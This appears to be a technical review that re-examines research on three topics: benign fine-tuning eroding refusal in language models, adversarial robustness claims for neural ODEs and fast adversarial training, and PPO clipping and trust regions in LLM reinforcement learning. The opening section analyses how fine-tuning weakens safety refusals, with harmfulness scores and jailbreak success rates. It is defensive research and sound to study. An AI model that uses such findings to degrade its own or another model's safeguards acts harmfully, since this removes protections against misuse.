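A modified example shows that the gap is real. Suppose refusal is perfect along the curve s = −w²/2, rather than wherever s = 0 as before, and the safety loss is ½λ(s + w²/2)². (This is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by √λ(s + w²/2), so it fits the paper's assumptions.) At the starting point, the sensitive direction is still s, and all three conditions hold with the same λ and γ. But the training path now follows the safe curve almost exactly, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸.

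The table gives the safety loss at t = 0.5, with λ = 100 and c = 1. In the last column, a fixed projector removes the s component from every update.

| Where refusal is perfect | Ordinary training | Fixed projector |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| s = −w²/2 | 0.003 | 0.78 |
| s = w²/2 | 3.5 | 0.78 |

The three conditions therefore don't guarantee a fourth-power loss. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training and adds a requirement, absent from the main result, that the coupling outweigh the rotation. The second row doesn't meet this requirement.

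The theorems also don't show that projection fails, because they describe training without it. Springer and colleagues argue that a projector protects only temporarily unless someone keeps updating it as the sensitive directions rotate. A fixed projector protects refusal completely in the first row but fails in the last two, and in the second row it does far more damage than ordinary training. A continuously updated projector would follow the curve exactly in the curved cases if training ran in continuous time, but finite steps would still leave the curve slightly, as tangent steps leave Wang and Fazlyab's disc.

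Even a repaired theorem would cover only gradient flow, and only for a short initial period of unknown length. Gradient descent can leave the path that gradient flow follows.

### Harmfulness scores and overlap

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small instruction-following models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets each. Another language model then rated their answers to 520 harmful prompts from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table shows the scores for the three benign datasets.

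| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

The researchers expected the other four datasets to weaken safety, and under full fine-tuning these produced scores from 3.65 to 4.51.

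The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LLaMA scores with LoRA are 1.10, slightly below the score without fine-tuning. Such exceptions are consistent with the theory, which applies only where the coupling is strong enough. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems damaged Qwen surprisingly badly, since mathematics was a mild task in the tests by Seth and colleagues. Those tests used larger models and more cautious settings, including a learning rate one-fifth of that in the Qwen runs.

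To connect the scores with the theory, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each model, where Δ is the total weight change and F is the Fisher matrix. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and compressed both F and Δ with a random projection. Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the benign datasets from the damaging ones, with one exception. With LoRA, it was not clearly related to harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less informative.

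The overlap score is about twice the safety loss that the Fisher approximation predicts, so these results give the approximation some support. They don't test the curvature explanation, because a large final overlap could also come from a gradient that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start. The paper doesn't measure that gradient's overlap, the coupling, or how the safety loss grows over time. Computing the score also requires the finished weights, so developers can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before fine-tuning.

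The missing measurement looks feasible because the third condition needs only the product Hg, which one can estimate by computing the gradient at two nearby points and dividing the difference by the distance between them. Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature calculation takes a prohibitive amount of compute, which is true of the full matrix H.

Their evidence for low-rank sensitivity is also weaker than it looks. An estimate from 100 responses can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even though the compressed space has 4,096 dimensions, so only the steep decline among them is informative.

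### Flattening and re-sharpening

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison by estimating F for both refusals and correct answers to science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science answers. This supports low-rank sensitivity, but refusals also resemble one another more than science answers do, which could concentrate their gradients.

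The two papers also use the same quadratic bound on the safety loss, and both conclude that avoiding gradient conflict with safety at the start of fine-tuning isn't enough to preserve safety. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. For one version of the model, attacks then succeeded on 54% of harmful prompts, compared with 83% after training on random examples.

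Springer and colleagues describe alignment as lying in sharply curved directions of the safety loss, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers, leaving the loss flat around the aligned model. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold in one output-side module of the last layer, while the middle layers became even flatter. Fine-tuning on science answers raised the last-layer value only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests internally, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal.

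A simpler possible explanation for these measurements is that the re-sharpening is a symptom of weaker refusal instead of its cause. Guo and colleagues estimated F from fixed refusal texts instead of the model's own responses. In the one-parameter model, this estimate is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusal. It falls a hundredfold when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and it rises 11.2-fold if p then drops to about 0.967. This wouldn't explain why the middle layers moved the other way.

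Flatness also gives less protection than one might expect. The fourth-power formula implies that training takes only 3.2 times as long to reach the same safety loss when λ is a hundred times smaller. The Fisher approximation can also be badly wrong over a long distance. If z falls by 5 from the point where p = 0.99, the probability of refusal drops to 0.40. The approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.12, but the true value is 0.86.

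Guo and colleagues tested two ways of limiting the damage, LoRA and ASAM (an optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama after it received extra safety training on 10,000 examples and was then fine-tuned on benign data. No attacks succeeded before the benign fine-tuning.

| Method | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
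|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The damage was easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports full recovery from a single safety example in five models. This suggests that much of what the models learned about harmful requests survives fine-tuning.

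Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. They present this as causal evidence that the last layer is responsible for the loss. But the model computes its next token directly from that activation, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever in the model the damage had occurred.

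Neither paper isolates the effect of the learning rate. Full fine-tuning in the experiments by Guo and colleagues took only 25 updates (100 examples, five passes, batches of 20). The Llama model in the table also lost 16 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which suggests that the updates were large. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings. One could test the role of step size by halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates on the same data. The damage should shrink if large steps cause it, and stay about the same if the flow itself bends into sensitive directions.

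## Re-tests of adversarial robustness claims

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In the usual test on photographs, the attacker may change each color value by at most ε, often 8/255 of the full range, which is hard for a person to notice. The finite steps in this section change the model's input, rather than a robot's position or a model's parameters as in earlier sections.

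A network is robust on an image if it gives the right answer for every permitted change to that image. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways of checking this. An attack searches for a counterexample, while verification aims to decide whether one exists, often by bounding the network's output over all permitted changes at once. If an attack fools the network on 40 of 100 images, the network is robust on at most 60. Most papers report this kind of upper limit as "robust accuracy".

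The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the loss and moves any input value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. If the gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking, PGD can fail even though adversarial examples exist.

### Networks defined by a differential equation

A layer of a residual network, a standard image classifier, computes y + f(y) from its input y, which is one Euler step of length 1. A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) replaces the stack of layers with the equation ẏ = f(y, t). The image supplies y(0), and the network's output comes from y(T), where T is the time horizon.

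Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that the continuous equation limits the effect of small input changes. If f changes by at most K per unit of change in y, two solutions that start a distance ε apart are at most e^(KT)ε apart at time T. Their theorem assumes that the step size h goes to zero, and they attribute the weakness of residual networks to h = 1. But the proof only needs the inequality (1 + hK)^n ≤ e^(nhK), which holds for every positive step size. The same bound therefore covers residual networks and can't explain why neural ODEs would be safer. It is also very loose, since with K = 0.1 and T = 500, the horizon they used for photographs, it allows a change to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

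*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) starts from the same bound and constrains the layers to keep K small. On CIFAR-10, this changed accuracy under PGD by less than 2 percentage points.

*Robust Prototypical Few-Shot Organ Segmentation with Regularized Neural-ODEs* (2022) describes another argument for robustness, that solution curves never cross. In one dimension, a solution that starts between two others must therefore stay between them. But an image has thousands of dimensions, so a curve can go around its neighbors without crossing them.

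Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built stability into the equation itself:

ẋ = σ(−Wᵀz − γx), ż = σ(Wx − γz),

where W holds the weights, σ is an increasing function and γ is a small damping constant. Without σ and γ, and with W = 1, this is the circling flow from the game xy, so the distance between two solutions never changes. The theorem for the full equation states that for any δ > 0, there is some ε > 0 such that inputs within ε of each other give outputs within δ, however long the horizon.

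The theorem doesn't specify the size of ε, so it can't establish robustness at 8/255. It also requires γ > 0, but the experiments used γ = 0. The proof also has a gap because it relies on the eigenvalues of the linearized equation at each point, which aren't enough in general when the linearization changes along the path.

### How the solver chooses its steps

A program has to approximate the solution of a neural ODE in finite steps. DOPRI5, a common solver for these equations, calculates each step with both a fourth-order and a fifth-order formula and uses the difference to estimate the error. It then multiplies the step size by roughly (tolerance/error)^(1/5). If the error is 32 times the tolerance, for example, the solver discards the step and tries one about half as long.

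The solver's step sizes therefore depend on the image. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 as PGD altered the image.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. SONet uses the stable equation throughout, while SOBlock uses it only in place of the first layer. The comparison network is a residual network trained on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

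| Test | SONet | SOBlock | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.36 | 91.57 | 76.29 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62 | 62.35 | 45.24 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25 | 55.43 | 44.70 |
| CW (gradients of a different loss) | 11.20 | 0 | 39.77 |
| SPSA (no gradients) | 15.10 | 11.68 | 65.97 |

Under 20-step PGD, the new networks looked much more robust than the adversarially trained one, but CW and SPSA reversed that ranking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) explains in its own check for masking that gradient-based attacks should normally do more damage because the attacker has more information. The adversarially trained network fits this pattern, but SOBlock did far worse under gradient-free SPSA than under PGD. These results don't contradict the stability theorem, which gives no guarantee at this ε.

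To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained larger versions of SOBlock with different solvers. Accuracy under PGD was 0% with fixed steps, for both Euler's method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta. With three adaptive solvers, it was between 58% and 71% after 20 PGD steps. Ordinary neural ODEs also scored 0% with fixed steps, but 36% to 43% with the adaptive solver DOPRI5. Huang and colleagues conclude that variations in the solver's steps perturb the gradients that PGD uses.

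The evidence for masking is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. CW also calculates gradients through the solver, yet it succeeded, so those gradients can't have been useless. Making DOPRI5's tolerance a hundred times stricter made the step size vary much less, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 71.20% to 63.87%. Each solver also had a separately trained network. A more direct test would take one trained network, calculate the attack with a fixed-step solver, and run the altered images through the adaptive one.

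### The reply about the time horizon

In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) attribute their neural ODE's robustness to its long time horizon rather than to the solver. With T = 1, the network was less robust than a residual network. With T = 500, it kept 25.07% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 and 20.24% at 20/255. They argue that if the solver were responsible, the network with the short horizon should have looked robust too.

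This doesn't rule out gradient masking, because both attacks in the paper, PGD and PGD with momentum, rely on gradients. A longer horizon also gives an adaptive solver more step sizes to vary, so both explanations could be true.

The 2020 paper by Chu and colleagues has more direct evidence, which favors masking. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a neural ODE with T = 100 had 75.23% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.5. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray. No network can then be right more often than the most common digit occurs, about 11% of the time. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples for more than 60% of the images.

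On CIFAR-10, the 2020 network with T = 500 had 59.15% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with 40 steps of 0.01, but it failed against Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The 2022 paper's network with T = 500 has the same accuracy without an attack, 69.94%, so it may be the same network. PGD with 10 steps of about 0.004 reduced the 2022 network's accuracy to 25.07%. If the two networks are the same, the apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack's step size.

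Running gradient-free attacks on networks that differ only in their horizon would settle the dispute, but no one seems to have published this test. Meanwhile, researchers continued to base robustness claims on stability. Kang and Ding (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, propose a network in which slightly different inputs converge to the same solution.

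Zeqiri and colleagues accept Huang and colleagues' finding and turn to verification. Adaptive solvers are difficult to verify because a range of inputs can lead to a continuous range of step sizes. Earlier work avoided this problem by analyzing the equation and ignoring the solver. Zeqiri and colleagues instead change the solver so that it can only keep its step size, or multiply or divide it by a fixed factor such as 2. A range of inputs then leads to finitely many sequences of steps. The verifier merges sequences that reach the same time with the same step size, and the resulting proof covers the steps the solver actually takes.

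### Training against a one-step attack

Adversarial training attacks the training images before each update and then trains the network on the altered versions. With PGD, this can make training about ten times slower. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) saves time by linearizing the loss and taking a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇loss).

If the gradient of the loss is (0.3, −2), the attack changes the input by (ε, −ε), and the predicted increase in the loss is 2.3ε. This is the best possible attack if the loss is linear over all permitted changes, but curvature can make it fail.

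Suppose an image has one pixel, and changing it by δ (in multiples of ε) gives a loss of 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at 0 is 4, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0 again. An attack with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5, where the loss is 1. Training on the FGSM example alone wouldn't reveal that the network is vulnerable.

In real networks, accuracy against multi-step attacks can collapse suddenly while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or rises. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points.

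| Attack used in training | Step size | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 7 steps | Not given | 82.46 | 50.69 |

FGSM training with a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. Stopping training before the collapse only partly helped the two failed settings. Their accuracy under PGD attack rose to about 39% and 40%, but accuracy without an attack fell to about 71%.

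### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by forcing every change in PGD training to be exactly ε or −ε. The network remained as robust as before, at 50.64% compared with 50.48%, so variety was not essential.

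Their explanation is that a random start shortens the average change to the image, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. For a step size α, the typical change per color value is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255 and a random start, a step of 10/255 gives a perturbation of about 7.1/255, but a step of 16/255 gives the full 8/255. This fits the failure at 16/255 in the table. If perturbation size is the reason, FGSM without a random start should work equally well with a step of 7/255, and it did. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for the full step without a random start.

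Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured how nearly linear the loss is. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random permitted change of it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear. Around the 23rd pass through the data, three things happened within one pass:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
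| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An experiment on a network with four filters gives causal evidence. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

Adding a random start to FGSM training worked up to ε = 9/255 but gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger values of ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

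### Repairs and explanations in 2025 and 2026

Later repairs also change the attack or the loss. *SORA* (2026) groups them into added randomness, regularization and adaptive step sizes. The last group includes a 2025 method that chooses a step size for each image.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same networks and training settings, with three runs each. They tested the methods with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free one. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights, which took more than twice as long.

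A method called ELLE scored 47.19% under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27. The AutoAttack figures would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%, so even a 50-step attack can miss most of a collapse in robustness. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28%, largely because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD during training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept its PGD accuracy at 44% to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, but the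 training loss varied by at most 7.5%, so gradient descent does little to reverse the drift. A three-step attack was misleading here too, giving a robust accuracy of 86% after the collapse.

Pan's repair resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan added it to a new one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the repair, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The reset triggered in only one of those runs, so the evidence for the repair itself is even weaker. The repair fails with plain FGSM training, where the running average of the weights eventually drifts too.

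The cause remains disputed. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. In this account, the trigger is the change the one-step attack makes to the image. That could explain why accuracy against FGSM rises as robustness disappears, and it is compatible with Pan's measurements of the weights.

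### Attack results and exact verification

A re-test can refute a claim of robustness but can't prove one, since a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones failed. Wong and colleagues measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples by comparing it with an exact verifier on two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66 | 96.7 |
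| FGSM from a random start | 97.53 | 96.8 |

PGD overstated the robustness of both networks by less than one percentage point, but it ranked them in the wrong order. The verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time at ε = 0.3 or for networks that process larger images. The published accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks in these disputes are therefore only upper limits on their robustness.

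## Audits of trust-region code and language-model training runs

TRPO estimates the KL divergence between the old and new policies and rejects the update if it exceeds a limit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Qi and colleagues call the dominant algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, doesn't check this and only stops rewarding moves beyond a certain point. Several teams have measured how far policies move anyway.

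### How clipping works

Let ρ be the new policy's probability for a sampled action divided by the old policy's probability, and let A be the action's estimated advantage. TRPO's surrogate is the average of ρA. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* replaces each term with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. If A = 1, the term rises with ρ until ρ = 1.2 and is flat from there. If A = −1, lowering ρ raises the term until ρ = 0.8. The minimum matters when a ratio has moved the wrong way. With A = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the term is 0.7 rather than 0.8, so it still has a slope that can correct the mistake.

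"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" says that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a set range. The ratio can still leave that range, for example when a step is too long. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), starting at z = 0. If the first action has an advantage of 1, the slope of its term in the objective is 0.5. A step size of 0.1 takes z to 0.05 and the ratio to about 1.02, while a step size of 10 takes z to 5 and the ratio to about 1.99. Clipping makes the term flat at 1.99, so later gradient steps on that term don't bring the ratio back.

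Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that clipping has no effect on the first step of every PPO update, because all ratios start at 1.

The other cause is shared parameters, and smaller steps don't remove it. Suppose z also controls a second state, where the old policy chose the same action with probability 0.9. The ratio there can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so PPO never clips it. If the action has a positive advantage in both states, the second state's gradient keeps raising z, and the first state's ratio climbs past 1.2 toward 2, even under gradient flow. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020) point out more generally in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* that PPO averages gradients over a batch, so an update can also change the policy at samples whose own gradient is zero. Clipping therefore makes out-of-range ratios less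 likely but doesn't prevent them.

### A bounded ratio and an unbounded divergence

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that any small enough update will push an out-of-range ratio further out if the gradient of the whole objective favors the move. They found that this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

They also proved that the KL divergence can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays within its limits. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sample contains only the first. The new policy leaves the first at 0.5, lowers the second to one in a million and adds the difference to the third. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is about 2.9, and it grows without bound as the second probability approaches zero.

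Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case with a single sample, whereas PPO trains on batches. If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation (half the average of |ρ − 1|) would be at most 0.1 and KL divergence at most about 0.02. So a ratio limit would define a real trust region if the program enforced it for all actions. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit would still be about 20 times too loose for TRPO's bound to certify an improvement.

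Wang and colleagues measured how much PPO changes the policy on six simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each and ε = 0.2. On three of the tasks (Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d), more than 30% of the probability ratios ended up outside the clipping range. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task, compared with the intended maximum of 1.2. Clipping was still useful, because when they raised ε to 0.6 or removed clipping, the ratios and divergences became much larger and training failed on all six tasks.

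Truly PPO adds a penalty on KL divergence once the divergence passes a threshold. This provably improves the policy if the penalty uses the largest divergence over all states and the coefficient from TRPO's theory. For a discount factor of 0.99, that coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The implementation uses a coefficient of 5 and measures divergence only at sampled states, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It earned about 15% more reward than PPO on Hopper and 25% more on Walker2d, but 6% less on Swimmer.

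### Implementation details and the learning rate

Engstrom and colleagues examined OpenAI's published PPO code and listed nine features that aren't part of the theory. For example, the code rescales rewards and observations, limits the size of gradients, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. The researchers then trained simulated robots with and without such features. They called PPO without these features PPO-M and TRPO with them TRPO+.

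One audit compared successive policies every 25 updates on the Humanoid task. PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all exceeded the ratio limit of 1.2, although TRPO isn't designed to enforce it. The average KL divergence stayed small for all three compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. It tended to rise throughout training with PPO-M, but peaked about halfway and then fell with full PPO. A falling learning rate could explain the difference, but full PPO and PPO-M also differ in other features.

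The table gives average rewards, each from at least 80 trained agents.

| Method | Limit on the update | Extra features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | Clipping | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | None | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL divergence | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL divergence | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

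The extra features generally made more difference than the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO without clipping also did well, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. It contradicts the original PPO paper too, where removing clipping lowered the average score on seven tasks from 0.82 to −0.39, worse than a random policy.

Step size probably explains much of the disagreement. The original paper removed clipping without changing its other settings. Engstrom and colleagues retuned the settings, and the best learning rates they found without clipping were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those for PPO. A small learning rate can therefore have much of the same effect as clipping. The small KL divergences they measured also came from well-tuned agents, so the same code could behave very differently with a larger learning rate.

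### Later confirmation

Xie and colleagues' alternative, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaces the clipped term with

ρA − (|A|/2ε)(ρ − 1)².

This objective is largest at ρ = 1 + ε when A is positive and at ρ = 1 − ε when A is negative. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, its slope at ρ = 1.5 is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5, so gradient ascent lowers the ratio, whereas PPO's slope there is zero.

The comparison of PPO and SPO covered six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, and measured the largest batch average of |ρ − 1| during training. With three-layer networks, PPO's value was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks, but 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six. SPO's value stayed below 0.2 on every task with both network sizes.

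Total variation can't exceed 1, so the expected average on fresh data can't exceed 2. Values in the thousands therefore show that the new policy had made some of the actions it trained on enormously more likely, and they don't measure divergence.

With seven layers instead of three, PPO earned less reward on all six tasks, while SPO earned more on five. Xie and colleagues didn't adjust the learning rate for the deeper networks, so a smaller one might have prevented PPO's decline. Staying within the limit didn't always lead to more reward. With three layers, PPO earned more than SPO on three tasks. On the task where PPO's average deviation reached 2,547, its reward was only about 6% below SPO's.

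### Rare and common tokens

Language-model developers often use GRPO, a version of PPO that keeps the clipping but estimates advantages by comparing several responses to the same prompt. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) still describes clipping as enforcing a limit on each token's probability ratio, whereas *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a limit on a noisy, single-sample proxy for divergence.

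Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is an especially poor proxy when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. For example, an update might raise one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lower another's from 0.99 to 0.80.

| Change | Ratio | Probability moved | With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | PPO clips it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | PPO allows it |

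Only the first change triggers clipping, although the second moves 19 times as much probability. A 20% limit on the relative change in a token's probability allows a token at 0.99 to fall by 0.198 but a token at 0.0001 to rise by only 0.00002.

Clipping can also slow learning. In a model that Qi and colleagues trained on mathematics, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus" were among the tokens that clipping affected most often. Removing the clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made another model learn faster.

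Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) tests divergence instead of the probability ratio. It drops a token's gradient if the divergence exceeds a threshold and the gradient would move that token's probability further from its old value. To save memory, the usual version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. Total variation is then the change in the sampled token's probability.

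DPPO handles the two changes in the table more sensibly, but the result depends on the threshold. A total-variation threshold of 0.15 allows the first change and blocks the second, but the threshold of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger runs allows both. Their KL version, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks the second change, which has a two-outcome KL divergence of about 0.18.

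DPPO doesn't enforce a trust region either. In the earlier example with three actions, the sampled action's probability doesn't change, so the two-outcome divergence is zero. A second version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would catch most such cases, although it performed about the same in training. Neither version pulls a policy back once it has moved too far. Wang and colleagues had tested a similar rule, triggered by KL divergence, in robot tasks and noted that it doesn't bound the divergence.

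### When the two policies differ from the start

The argument about PPO's first step relied on every ratio starting at 1. In language-model training, they often don't, because the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them round differently, partly because they add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.0010 and the training program gives it 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3 before any update.

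*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of rounding differences by using a generating program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems, using a basic method with one update per batch and no clipping. Training reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with an ordinary generating program, but reached 0.753 with the exact one. Scores on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067 in the ordinary run and reached 0.534 in the exact one. Only the generating program differed between the runs, which is strong evidence that rounding differences alone can ruin a run.

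Clipping did not solve the problem in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. The exact program kept the reward at about 0.93. When they calculated ratios from the generating program's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4. When the training program recalculated the old probabilities, as it does in many projects, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and later to nearly zero.

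The usual monitoring missed the early decline in the recalculated run, where estimates of KL divergence stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps. Those estimates compare the training program with itself, so they can't detect differences between it and the program that writes the responses.

### Which training runs collapsed

Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region is still necessary at the very low learning rates common in fine-tuning language models, such as 10⁻⁶. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually get every problem right. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and the program made four updates per batch.

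The table shows the main variants. All of them weight each token's gradient by its probability ratio, and some cap that weight at 3.

| Limit on updates | Old probabilities from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Collapsed |
| None, weights capped | – | Collapsed earlier |
| Ratio clipping | Training program | Collapsed |
| Ratio clipping, weights capped | Training program | Collapsed earlier |
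| DPPO with KL divergence | Training program | Collapsed |
| DPPO with KL divergence or total variation | Generating program | Stable, nearly perfect reward |

Even with a very small learning rate, training needed a trust region, and the trust region had to be centered on the policy that wrote the responses. In the runs without a limit, the difference between the two programs grew until performance collapsed.

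To find the harmful updates, the researchers added one rule to the version without a limit. If a response had a negative advantage, the program ignored any token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. This stabilized training, although such tokens never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Training collapsed when the researchers raised the threshold to 0.8, and also when they used the training program's recalculated probabilities. Because they changed one rule at a time, this is good evidence that a few large drops in probability caused the instability in this test.

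As with Trust Region Masking, the improvement bounds can't explain why DPPO worked. DPPO's total-variation threshold of 0.15 would have to be about 1,700 times smaller for the classical bound to fall below 1 on an 8,000-token response.

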